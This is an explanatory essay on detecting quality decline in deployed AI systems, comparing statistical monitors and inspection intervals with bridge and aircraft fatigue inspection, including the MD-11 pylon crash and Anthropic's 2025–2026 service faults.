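A monitor of live use has to work while conditions change. The best-known demonstration of how hard this is comes from the Z24, a concrete road bridge over the motorway between Bern and Zurich. Before its demolition in 1998, engineers recorded its vibration and temperature for almost a year, then deliberately damaged it in stages, for example by lowering one of its piers.

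Every bridge vibrates most easily at certain natural frequencies, which depend on its stiffness k and mass m:

f ∝ √(k/m)

Damage makes a bridge less stiff, which lowers its natural frequencies. A 10% loss of stiffness lowers them by about 5%. But Bart Peeters and Guido De Roeck found that the first four frequencies of the Z24 bridge varied by 14 to 18% over the months when it was healthy. The main reason was frost, which hardened the asphalt on the deck and made the whole bridge stiffer. A bridge that cracked in autumn might therefore have higher frequencies in January than it had before it cracked.

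Peeters and De Roeck dealt with this by using the healthy months to learn how the frequencies depend on temperature. They could then predict the frequency for any day and compare the prediction with the measurement. The healthy record has to include the relevant conditions. The relationship changed sharply around freezing point, so a baseline from summer alone would have given wrong predictions for winter.

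For an AI service, the mix of requests plays the part of the weather. Suppose that a system fails on 2% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones, and that a fifth of requests are hard. Later, a fault makes both failure rates half as high again, but a new group of customers with simple questions has joined:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, easy requests | 2% | 3% |
| Failure rate, hard requests | 20% | 30% |
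| Share of hard requests | 20% | 10% |
| Overall failure rate | 5.6% | 5.7% |

The overall failure rate hardly changes. If the operator instead applies the new failure rates to the old mix of requests, the result is 8.4%, and the damage is obvious. A rush of difficult requests can also raise the overall failure rate of a healthy system.

This correction works only if the operator knows which differences between requests matter. A bridge engineer can measure temperature, but no instrument measures the difficulty of a request. Damage to an AI system may also change the mix of requests, whereas a crack in a bridge does not change the temperature. If a system becomes bad at hard tasks, people may stop giving it those tasks, and its overall failure rate could then fall.

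### Does recovery slow down before a collapse?

All these monitors check for signs of one particular failure. Research on ecosystems and climate suggests a more general warning sign. Many systems that return to a stable state after a disturbance do so more slowly as they approach a point where that state disappears. In 2009, Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed using this effect, called critical slowing down, as an early warning for sudden shifts in many kinds of complex system.

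A ball in a bowl shows why. In a steep bowl, a ball that someone pushes aside soon rolls back to the bottom. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball returns more and more slowly, and once the bowl is flat it does not return at all. In the simplest mathematical version, a system's distance d from its normal state follows

dₜ₊₁ = φdₜ + random disturbance

The number φ is the share of any deviation that remains after one step. As φ approaches 1, recovery slows, and the disturbances pile up instead of fading:

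| φ | Steps to recover halfway | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 7.1 |

The typical deviation, in units of a typical disturbance, is 1/√(1 − φ²). An observer can therefore look for slower recovery, wider variation in readings, and successive readings that are more alike. In a 2012 laboratory experiment, Annelies Veraart and colleagues slowly increased the light stress on a culture of cyanobacteria, diluting it from time to time, and found that it recovered from the dilutions more slowly as it approached collapse.

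No published study seems to have shown critical slowing down in a deployed AI system, and several of the failures in this field are unlikely to produce it. For example, a routing error introduced by a software change does not approach a tipping point gradually. Critical slowing down also requires something that pulls the system back to normal, so fatigue cracks do not show it either, because a crack does not shrink back after a load.

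Agents that correct their own mistakes are a better candidate. Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes in the context made further mistakes more likely, at least in models that did not reason first. If that effect grew stronger during a run, an agent would take longer to recover from each mistake and eventually stop recovering. Şenol's dialogues showed no sign of this, since repeated replies at the same turn became more alike as the model failed, but the theory concerns variation from one turn to the next.

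Short runs also make the effect hard to detect. With 20 readings, an estimate of φ near 0.5 is typically off by about 0.2, so a monitor could easily miss a real change within the 20 turns in which Şenol's models collapsed.

An operator could measure recovery more directly by copying an agent's session at several points, inserting the same small error into each copy, and counting the steps until the agent corrects it. Min and colleagues have shown that researchers can restore an agent's working environment to an exact earlier state. If recovery took two steps early in the run and ten steps later, the agent might be close to failure, although nobody has measured how often runs that end well show the same slowdown.

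## How can an inspection method prove that it finds what it should?

Before relying on a recovery test like that, an operator would want to know how often it misses an agent that is about to fail and how often it flags a healthy one. Engineers have the same problem with ultrasonic and eddy-current inspection, so they run trials in which inspectors examine parts containing flaws that only the organisers know about.

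### Trials on parts with known flaws

The main American guide to these trials is the Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), also known as MIL-HDBK-1823A. A trial aims to determine the largest crack that a method can miss, rather than the smallest it can find, because a missed crack may break the part.

The trial needs at least 60 flawed places if inspectors report only "crack" or "no crack", but 40 are enough if the instrument measures signal strength, because each reading contains more information. The organisers also include at least three times as many unflawed places, to discourage guessing and to count false alarms. They pick inspectors at random from the people who will do the real work, rather than using only the best one, and make sure nobody becomes familiar with the specimens.

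The results give the probability of detection, or POD, which is the share of cracks of a given size that the method finds. Analysts fit a smooth curve to them, for example

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + (a₅₀/a)^k)

Here a is the crack length, a₅₀ is the length at which inspectors find half the cracks, and k determines how steeply the curve rises. If a₅₀ is 2 mm and k is 3.17, inspectors find 10% of 1 mm cracks, 50% of 2 mm cracks, 90% of 4 mm cracks and 99% of 8 mm cracks.

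The crack size that inspectors find 90% of the time, called a₉₀, is 4 mm in this example. But a trial with other specimens would have given a slightly different curve, and the best estimate of a₉₀ is too low about half the time. Engineers therefore rate a method by a more cautious figure, a₉₀/₉₅. If they repeated the trial many times, a₉₀/₉₅ would be at least as large as the true a₉₀ in 95% of them. It might be 5 mm here, and more specimens would usually bring it closer to 4 mm.

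### Finding 29 out of 29

A simpler trial uses cracks of only one size. NASA requires 29 of them, and an inspector who finds all 29 has shown a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The number comes from a short calculation. An inspector who really finds 90% of such cracks would find all 29 with a probability of

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

A less able inspector would have an even smaller chance. The probability of a perfect score is therefore below 5% unless the true detection rate is above 90%. With 28 cracks, an inspector with a 90% detection rate would have a 5.2% chance of a perfect score, just above the 5% limit.

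An inspector who finds 95% of cracks, which is better than required, gets a perfect score on the test only 23% of the time. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* explains that an inspector who misses one crack may be given 17 more, and passes by finding all of them. A score of 45 out of 46 would meet the standard in a single test of 46 cracks, but the second chance gives an inspector with a true rate of 90% two ways to pass. The probability is 4.7% for finding every crack the first time and 2.5% for missing one and then finding the next 17. The total is 7.2%, so the confidence is about 93%.

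The 29 cracks must also all be different. AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, part of an online handbook on damage-tolerant design, warns against inspecting the same set twice and counting 58 results. If a crack is unusually easy to find, it will be just as easy the second time.

### Why inspections in the field find less

Under good conditions, well-trained inspectors with hand-held eddy-current probes can reliably find surface cracks about 0.8 to 1 mm long on some structures, according to AFGROW's *NDI Methods Summary*. For routine inspections, the US Air Force assumes that cracks must be much larger to be found reliably. AFLCMC's *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018) sets the assumed size at 6.4 mm on flat aluminium and 12.7 mm on tight curves, unless a trial has shown that inspectors can find smaller cracks. Guiding the probe with a straight edge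 lowers the figure for flat surfaces to 5.1 mm.

These are planning figures, based partly on experience, so the gap does not directly measure how much worse inspectors do in the field. There is more direct evidence that they do worse than engineers had hoped. In a 1970s study named "Have Cracks, Will Travel", researchers took cracked specimens around Air Force bases. AFGROW reports that the results showed a need for more reliable inspection. The FAA later found substantial variation among 42 airline inspectors and called this not unusual. AANC's *Reliability Assessment at Airline Inspection Facilities* says that earlier trials had not fully addressed human factors.

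Cracks of the same size can also produce signals of different strength, as AFGROW's *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations* points out. Suppose 3 mm cracks give an average signal of 150 units with a standard deviation of 40, and the instrument raises an alarm at 100. It will miss about one in nine of these cracks, even if the inspector does everything right.

Averaging over different kinds of part can hide such differences. The Department of Defense gives an example with real data from four engine disks. Analysts who treated the results as one large trial got an a₉₀/₉₅ of 3.4 mm. The larger sample made their average precise, but that average described none of the disks. The four curves were so far apart that a realistic figure for the next disk was 20 mm.

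### Damaged models as test pieces

NASA says that making 400 cracked specimens for one trial would now cost too much. Damaged copies of an AI model are much cheaper. TinyChange uses altered models as test pieces of this kind, but grades them by how much they were changed. The fall in accuracy is a better counterpart to crack length for rating a monitor of quality.

A trial would then follow the handbook fairly closely. The developer makes many copies of the system with different kinds and amounts of damage, and measures how much accuracy each has lost, using a much larger test than the monitor's. The monitor checks these copies along with a larger number of healthy systems. A curve fitted to the results gives the loss of accuracy that the monitor detects 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. Checking one damaged copy 60 times would not replace checking 60 different copies, just as inspectors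 cannot count the same crack twice.

Equal falls in accuracy can also produce different signals. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, compared models with compressed versions that use less precise numbers to save memory and computing time. They recorded how much accuracy each version lost, and on how many questions the result changed from right to wrong or the reverse:

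| Compressed version | Fall in accuracy (points) | Questions with a changed result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | None | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit attention (KV-FP8) | 0.79 | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit numbers (w8a8) | 0.61 | 4.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 4-bit weights | 0.87 | 10.6% |

A monitor that counted changed results would give almost the same reading for the first two versions, although only one had become worse. It would also give the Mistral version a reading two and a half times as high as the larger Llama's, although their losses were fairly similar. A single curve for all kinds of damage could therefore mislead a developer, as the combined curve for the four disks did.

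### How small a drop can a monitor detect?

For a monitor that tracks accuracy, statistics alone give part of the answer. Şenol derives a lower limit on the drop in accuracy that such a monitor can detect.

Suppose the monitor checks the last W turns in each of m dialogues, giving mW answers, each right or wrong. The chance of a right answer is p₀ before the fault and p₁ after it, so the drop is δ = p₀ − p₁. The standard deviation of a single answer is σ₀ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)) before the fault and σ₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁)) after it. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of their average is that of a single answer divided by √(mW).

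Let α be the accepted probability of a false alarm, and let z_q be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. For example, z₀.₉₅ is 1.645. The monitor must then set its alarm threshold at

k = p₀ − z₁₋α σ₀/√(mW)

After the fault, the average varies around p₁. To fall below k with a probability of at least β, which is the required chance of detection, it needs enough room:

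k − p₁ ≥ z_β σ₁/√(mW)

Inserting the formula for k and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁)/√(mW)

Suppose the baseline accuracy is 0.8, the window is 20 turns, the chance of a false alarm is 5% and the chance of detection is 80%. For one dialogue, a drop of 0.24, to 0.56, satisfies the formula, since (1.645 × 0.40 + 0.84 × 0.50)/√20 is about 0.24. The table also gives the limits for more dialogues, for the 90% detection rate that aircraft inspectors use, and for a monitor that checks after every turn from 34 to 100. Such a monitor has 67 chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a stricter threshold at each check.

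| Dialogues combined | One check, 80% detection | One check, 90% detection | 67 checks, 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Real monitors probably do worse than this, since Şenol's simulated monitors needed a drop of about 0.5 in a single dialogue. Neighbouring turns are also not fully independent, which further raises the smallest drop a monitor can detect. Better statistics can't remove this limit, because halving the detectable drop takes about four times as many answers. This monitor would need about 110,000 answers to detect a drop of 0.003 (0.3 percentage points).

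### Comparing two versions question by question

Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of that size with about 20,000 questions. They gave both versions of a model the same questions and compared the results one by one, using a test that the statistician McNemar introduced in 1947. Here is a small made-up example with 1,000 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 770 | 30 |
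| **Old version wrong** | 15 | 185 |

The old version scores 80.0% and the new one 78.5%. If these scores came from two separate sets of questions, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 20% of the time, so the gap would be weak evidence that the new version is worse.

The paired test uses only the 45 questions on which the versions differ. If neither version is better, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either one. The chance that at least 30 of the 45 would favor the old version is then only 1.8%, so this result is fairly good evidence that the new version is worse. Pairing helps because both versions answer the same questions, so a selection that happens to be easy or hard affects them equally.

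The 0.3-point result came from Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy fell from 57.15% to 56.87% with 8-bit attention. Roughly 450 answers changed from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. This is close to the limit of what the method can detect. Kübler and colleagues also combined the results from different sets of questions in two other ways, and one gave 7.6%, above their 5% threshold. But the same compression clearly harmed the smaller Llama model, which makes a real effect more plausible.

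They also tested the method on healthy systems by running the unchanged 8-billion-weight model again, then with different software, on a single chip and on an older type of chip. Rounding changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results each time, but the test flagged none of these runs. It did flag a 4-bit version of the larger model, whose score had collapsed to 17.7%. The score dropped much less when they ran that version in another program, so the main fault was probably a bug in the serving software.

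A fixed threshold for a drop in score is less reliable than a paired test. *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model answered the same 150 mathematics problems ten times and scored between 81.3% and 86.0%. A rule that treats any three-point gap as a decline would have raised a false alarm for 10 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, while a paired test raised none.

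### Questions that never change their result

In the made-up example, 955 of the 1,000 questions cost money to run but had no influence on the test. Removing them would leave 30 changes for the worse and 15 for the better, which give the same probability of 1.8%. Cracks that every inspector finds, or that every inspector misses, are almost as useless in a trial, and AFGROW recommends choosing most of the cracks from the sizes in between.

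It is hard to know in advance which questions will have different results. Kübler and colleagues ran the smaller Llama model ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of a test called MMLU-Pro. For 5,604 questions, the result was the same every time. Running only the others, little more than half the test, would have caught 86% of the changes caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by 8-bit attention. LiveNerf uses the same idea in its 78 uncertain questions.

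A shortened test no longer gives the model's overall accuracy. It could also miss a fault that mainly affects questions the model used to answer reliably, so it makes sense to run the full set occasionally.

### What a clean record says about false alarms

The arithmetic of 29 out of 29 also applies to healthy systems. Suppose that a monitor raises no alarm in n healthy runs. If its true false-alarm rate were f, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

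f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Healthy runs without an alarm | False-alarm rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

In one of Şenol's more promising results, a monitor that combined six dialogues detected all three kinds of scheduled change in two models. But each model had only two healthy groups for comparison, and the monitor raised a false alarm in one of the four. Even for the model with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 78%.

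The Department of Defense asks for tests on at least 100 flaw-free places when the false-alarm rate must be below 1%. By the formula, even if those 100 tests produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be almost 3%, so they give a rough estimate but don't prove that the rate is below 1%.

A false-alarm rate matters more when real faults are rarer. The handbook describes an inspection that finds 90% of flawed parts and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If 30 parts in 10,000 are flawed, the inspection raises 27 correct alarms and 997 false ones, so fewer than 3% of its alarms are real. The handbook therefore advises against judging a method by its ROC curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms and doesn't reflect how rare or how large the flaws are. The AUROC is the area under that curve, so it has the same weaknesses, as well as the timing problem found in the PREWARN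 experiments.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A developer who doesn't plant faults may not notice that a monitor is broken. Şenol's original monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34. When Şenol inserted an artificial drop at turn 31, the monitor never detected it by turn 33, while a redesigned one detected a drop of 0.3 in 45% of cases and a drop of 0.5 in nearly all. A programming error had kept another detector from ever raising an alarm, which on a dashboard would have looked as if nothing was wrong.

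Natural faults are also too rare to provide enough cases for a trial, and engineers repair the ones they find. But success in detecting artificial flaws may not carry over to natural ones. The Department of Defense warns that notches cut into metal with electric sparks are not enough to assess how an instrument responds to real fatigue cracks. A notch is open, while the faces of a crack may touch.

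Planted damage to a model usually affects every request, but many real faults affect only some. Suppose a routing error cuts accuracy from 80% to 40% on 0.8% of requests. Overall accuracy falls by about 0.3 points, as it did with the compressed Llama. A monitor that checks one dialogue at a time might detect the routing error, because the drop within an affected dialogue is large, but it could not detect a 0.3-point drop spread evenly over all dialogues. A trial that used only one of these faults would give the monitor the wrong rating for the other.

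Engineers sometimes correct for the difference between real cracks and artificial notches. When unexpected cracks appeared in an aircraft engine, its manufacturer had no time for a full trial. Its engineers compared the signals from real cracks and notches in the laboratory, then used the comparison to adjust detection rates measured on notches in the engine's own geometry. An AI developer could do something similar by putting old bugs back into a test copy of the system. Anthropic, for instance, could restore the fault that deleted Claude Code's reasoning and compare the monitor's readings with those for planted damage of equal size.

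Part of such a collection has to stay secret from the people who build the monitor. The Department of Defense criticises the common practice of adjusting a method until it does well on a familiar set of specimens, since the improvement may not extend to real parts. A developer could reserve some kinds of fault for the final trial.

Few companies will have a long list of suitable bugs. If a developer restores five old faults and the monitor finds all of them, the same arithmetic supports a detection rate of only 55%, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. To support 90% with natural faults alone, the developer would need 29 different faults of similar size, and the monitor would have to find them all.

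## How often should a deployed system be inspected?

Even a proven inspection method fails if a crack can grow to its critical size between inspections. Under the USAF standard MIL-STD-1530C, aircraft engineers therefore estimate how long a crack takes to grow from detectable to critical size, and schedule inspections no further apart than half that time.

### Two chances to find each crack

In the worked example, a crack takes about 28,000 load cycles to grow from 5 mm to 25 mm, so inspectors have to return at least every 14,000 cycles. Engineers schedule the first inspection in a similar way, but start from the largest flaw a new part is likely to contain. If that flaw is 1.27 mm, the crack takes about 78,000 cycles to reach 25 mm, so the first inspection is due by 39,000 cycles.

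| Cycles | Event | Crack length |
|---|---|---|
| 39,000 | First inspection | 3.4 mm |
| 53,000 | Second inspection | 5.6 mm |
| 67,000 | Third inspection | 11.3 mm |
| 78,000 | The part breaks | 25 mm |

The first inspection will probably find nothing, but each of the next two has a good chance of finding the crack. If each finds 90% of such cracks and the misses are independent, both will miss only one crack in a hundred. In practice, a crack that escapes one inspection is more likely than others to escape the next.

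The spare time also allows for errors in the growth estimate. AFGROW's *Slow Crack Growth Structure* attributes a similar factor of two to differences in materials, manufacturing quality and inspection reliability. Cruder inspections need a larger margin. For damage that crews look for by walking round the aircraft, AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth* gives a factor of five, so if they check every 10 flights, the damaged structure must survive 50 flights.

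A factor of two leaves little room for error. If the loads in the worked example are 25% higher than engineers assumed, the Paris law implies that the crack grows almost twice as fast at any given length, and it becomes critical at 16 mm instead of 25 mm. The time from detectable to critical size falls from 28,000 cycles to about 11,500. A crack could then grow from undetectable to critical between two inspections 14,000 cycles apart.

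### The engine mount of UPS Flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 cargo aircraft, lost its left engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. It crashed just beyond the runway, killing the three crew members and 12 people on the ground.

The engine hung from a pylon under the wing. Two metal lugs at the back of the pylon held a bearing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found fatigue cracks in both lugs. According to its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the aircraft had flown 21,043 cycles, each a takeoff and a landing, and the next special detailed inspection of the lugs was not due until 29,200. Mechanics had last done a detailed visual inspection of the mount four years before the crash, and had greased the bearing 17 days before it.

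The race had broken too. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes fatigue cracks that started around its entire circumference, at the edge of a groove on the inside. The cracks covered about 75% of the fracture surface, and the rest had broken from overload.

Boeing, which is responsible for the MD-11, had known about broken races since 2002. In 2007 a maintenance company found a broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft with only 6,058 cycles. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that Boeing decided this was not a safety issue. Boeing's analysis of the lug crack showed "practically no growth", and it expected one lug to hold if the other failed. Flight 2976 disproved that expectation, and the crack growth analysis looks very doubtful.

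In 2014 Boeing applied to postpone the first detailed inspection of the lugs from 19,900 cycles to 29,260. It supported the application with a calculation of their fatigue life, and the FAA agreed. Under the old limit, the aircraft would have been due for the inspection about 1,100 cycles before it crashed. Nobody has shown that the cracks were large enough to find at that point, so it is unclear whether the earlier inspection would have prevented the crash.

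Broken bearing races can change how the load divides between the lugs. According to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*, an FAA witness said at an NTSB hearing in May 2026 that this kind of bearing failure could make the lugs less resistant to fatigue, and that the bearing should therefore have been classified as a principal structural element. That would have brought it under the damage tolerance rules. A crack growth calculation that is accurate for a lug with a sound bearing can be badly wrong once the bearing breaks.

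Mechanics doing the visual check could recognise a failed bearing only after its race had broken completely and the pieces stuck out beyond the lugs. Boeing added this check to the maintenance manual but not to the approved maintenance schedule, and UPS never required it (Funk, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, 2026). UPS says it relied on Boeing's assurance that the existing inspections were sufficient.

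Investigators found ten earlier bearing failures on MD-11s. Operators had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both, so neither had the full record. For aircraft with a known fatigue problem, the FAA's *Fatigue Management Programs for In-Service Issues* (2012) recommends collecting clean results as well as cracks, along with the aircraft's age at each inspection. A list of cracks alone does not show whether three cracks were found in 30 inspections or 3,000, which would call for very different schedules.

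After the crash, UPS found broken races on three more of its MD-11s and retired the fleet. FedEx resumed flying its own in May 2026 and must now replace the bearings every 4,000 cycles, whether or not they show damage. This returns the bearing to the safe-life approach, which does not depend on finding cracks. Funk reported in July that the NTSB's final report might not appear until early 2027.

### Three numbers for an AI system

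To calculate an inspection interval for an AI system, an operator would need to know how fast damage grows, the smallest amount a test can reliably detect, and the amount that makes the system unacceptable. For most kinds of damage, at least one of these is unknown.

| Type of damage | Growth rate | Detectable amount | Critical amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | Fairly steady | Very small, because the server can report its memory use | The memory runs out |
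| Repeated edits to the weights | Irregular, and different for each editing method | Depends on the test | The operator has to choose a lowest acceptable score |
| Changes in the outside world | Different for each model, even on the same data | Depends on how many new cases have known outcomes | The operator has to choose a lowest acceptable score |
| Faulty software or settings | None, because the effect arrives at once | Depends on the test | The fault may exceed it on the first day |

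Repeated editing is the closest analogue to a growing fatigue crack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with MEMIT, Llama 3 began to decline after about 1,000 edits. If an operator's test can first detect the decline after 1,200 edits, and the model becomes unacceptable after 1,600, the operator has 400 edits in which to catch it and should test at least every 200. But these figures apply only to that model and that method. Running a quick test after every batch probably takes less work than calculating the right interval.

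Operators could also calculate an inspection interval for a predictive model in a slowly changing world. Suppose a hospital's model loses half a percentage point of accuracy each month. The hospital's test can detect a loss of two points, and its doctors consider a loss of five unacceptable. The loss takes six months to grow from two points to five, so the hospital should test every three months.

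If the model predicts whether patients will survive for 90 days, however, the hospital learns the answers three months late. That leaves only three months between the first reliable sign of trouble and an unacceptable loss, so the hospital should test every six weeks. Even that interval is short enough only if the model declines steadily. Vela and colleagues found models whose errors stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply, and no fixed interval based on the early months would suit those.

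*Airframe Digital Twin Spiral 1* (Wang, Asher and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for the US Air Force that predicts crack growth in each aircraft, then corrects the prediction using records of that aircraft's flights and inspections. Engineers can order an inspection when the estimated chance of failure becomes too high, instead of waiting for a fixed date. An AI operator could similarly revise its inspection interval after every test, provided that the damage does grow.

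Another aviation rule doesn't require a growth rate. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) covers new aircraft that enter service before their full-scale fatigue test is complete. None of these aircraft may fly more than half as many cycles as the test specimen has completed so far. A similar rule might suit long agent runs, for which nobody has a reliable growth rate. An operator that has tested an agent thoroughly on 400-step runs would stop customers' runs at 200 steps until it had tested longer ones.

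### When damage arrives in steps

Most of the reported declines in AI services came from faulty changes, for which half of the growth time is zero. A regular test can still limit how long such a fault lasts. If a fault can arrive at any time, the test runs every T days, and each test has an independent chance p of detecting it, the average delay is

D = T(1/p − 1/2)

On average, half an interval passes before the first test. Each miss then adds a full interval, and the average number of misses is 1/p − 1.

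| Test | Chance of detecting the fault | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough, every 30 days | 95% | 17 days |
| Thorough, every 7 days | 95% | 3.9 days |
| Weaker, every day | 30% | 2.8 days |
| Very weak, every hour | 5% | 20 hours |

A weak test can therefore work better than a good one if it runs often enough. Aircraft engineers cannot inspect that often when they must remove an engine to reach a bearing. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. An hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise one about every four days. If a test never exercises the faulty part of the system, p is zero and repeating the test will not detect the fault.

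Most steps come from changes the operator makes, so the obvious time to test is right after each change, or before customers receive it. A gradual rollout limits the harm from whatever the test misses. For example, a service might have a million sessions a day, 5% of which normally go badly. A faulty update that doubles this rate to 10% would cause 50,000 extra bad sessions a day if everyone got it at once, but 500 if only 1% of users got it at first.

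By Şenol's formula, the operator would need to check only about 220 sessions in that first group to have a 90% chance of detecting the fault, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A fault like Anthropic's routing error, which at first affected 0.8% of requests, would require far more checks. If the failure rate doubled only in that share, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 5.04%, and the operator would need to check about 2.5 million sessions.

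This probably explains why gradual rollouts did not prevent the decline at Anthropic in August 2025. Anthropic was already releasing changes to small groups first and checking samples by hand, but its evaluations did not show the decline. Starting with a small group helps only if someone can tell that the group is getting worse answers.

### What Anthropic promised

After both of its investigations, Anthropic announced new checks. Most of them correspond to a particular fault.

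| Commitment | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| September 2025: run quality tests continuously on the live system | Requests sent to the wrong servers |
| September 2025: check new releases for unexpected characters | Thai or Chinese words in English answers |
| April 2026: run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt | The limit on answer length |
| April 2026: use longer trial periods, more tests and gradual rollouts for changes that might lower quality | The lower default reasoning effort |
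| April 2026: have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code | The repeated loss of reasoning |

In September 2025 the company also promised better tools for investigating users' complaints without weakening privacy. It said it still needed continuous feedback from users in addition to its own tests.

The faults of spring 2026 came after the first set of promises and lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. The continuous tests may still have worked, because the faults were in Claude Code and related products. The programming interface through which other companies use the model was unaffected, so tests of the model's servers could have looked normal throughout. Anthropic says that neither its evaluations nor its own staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first.

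Putting more staff on the public version, as promised, might not have caught the lost reasoning either. A separate change to how the tool displayed its thinking hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested external versions.

Inspecting the change itself looks more promising in this case. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the related code, a reviewer based on Opus 4.7 found the bug, while one based on Opus 4.6 did not. The company is now giving its review tool access to more of the related code. One success on a known bug isn't enough to estimate the detection rate, but the test takes very little effort to repeat on other old bugs.

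Anthropic's two accounts do not specify how long a trial period lasts, how many live sessions the company tests or how small a decline it can detect. An outsider therefore cannot calculate how long the next fault of a given size is likely to last.

### One inspection, and one fault, for every copy

Two aircraft of the same model differ in their flaws, repairs and flights, so inspecting one proves little about the other. Mechanics found the broken races on three of UPS's remaining MD-11s only because they examined each aircraft. An AI company can run thousands of exact copies of the same weights, so the result of one thorough examination of the weights applies to every copy.

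The systems around the weights differ, though. At its peak, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own platform, 0.18% on Amazon's, and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A sensible inspection plan would therefore examine the weights after each update, test each type of server separately, and sample conversations and stored memories, which differ for every user.

Running identical copies of an AI system also removes an early warning that aviation gets from differences between aircraft. Aircraft in a fleet have different ages, so the oldest or most heavily used usually crack first, and engineers can inspect the rest before they fail. The MD-11's record shows that people can fail to act on this warning. A faulty update to an AI system can harm every user on the same day. A gradual rollout restores some of the warning, because faults can appear among the first users before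 the rest receive the update.

However, operators can return software to an earlier version. Anthropic restored its earlier token-selection code for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September 2025, nine days after releasing the faulty version, and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also restored the earlier code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the fault there.

Being able to reverse an update changes how an operator should respond to a doubtful alarm. Engineers want strong evidence before grounding a fleet of aircraft because doing so is so expensive, but fairly weak evidence can justify reversing last night's update, since that may only delay a feature. The evidence should be stronger if the update fixed something serious, such as a security hole. Reversing an update also does not undo what the system has already done.

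### What regulators require

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a plan for monitoring them after release. Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, with effort proportionate to the risk. The article does not set a testing interval or the smallest decline that providers must be able to detect. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as applicant-screening software.

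The Act is more exact about what providers must do after harm. Under Article 73, a provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. A provider must also have a high-risk system assessed again after a substantial modification, but a new load-balancing rule or an extra line in a system prompt would probably not count as substantial. Changes of that size caused several of Anthropic's faults.

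The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further in linking tests to changes. The maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a plan that describes future updates, the tests for each one and the acceptable results. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application each time. The agency finalised its guidance on such plans in December 2024.

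The FDA's approach to slow decline is less settled. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers explain how they will monitor a device in use. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure performance in hospitals and clinics, and what should trigger a closer examination. Neither document sets intervals or thresholds for all devices, though an individual manufacturer's plan may contain them.

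The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, recommends monitoring AI systems in production and having plans for user feedback, incidents, recovery and changes. Organisations decide how often to test and how sensitive the tests should be.

Civil aviation has no universal interval either, because a wing and a door frame crack at different rates. But the FAA expects manufacturers to base inspections on the smallest damage inspectors can detect and on how fast it grows. The inspections needed to prevent a catastrophic failure then go into a section of the maintenance instructions that airlines must follow. None of the three AI frameworks requires a comparable calculation.
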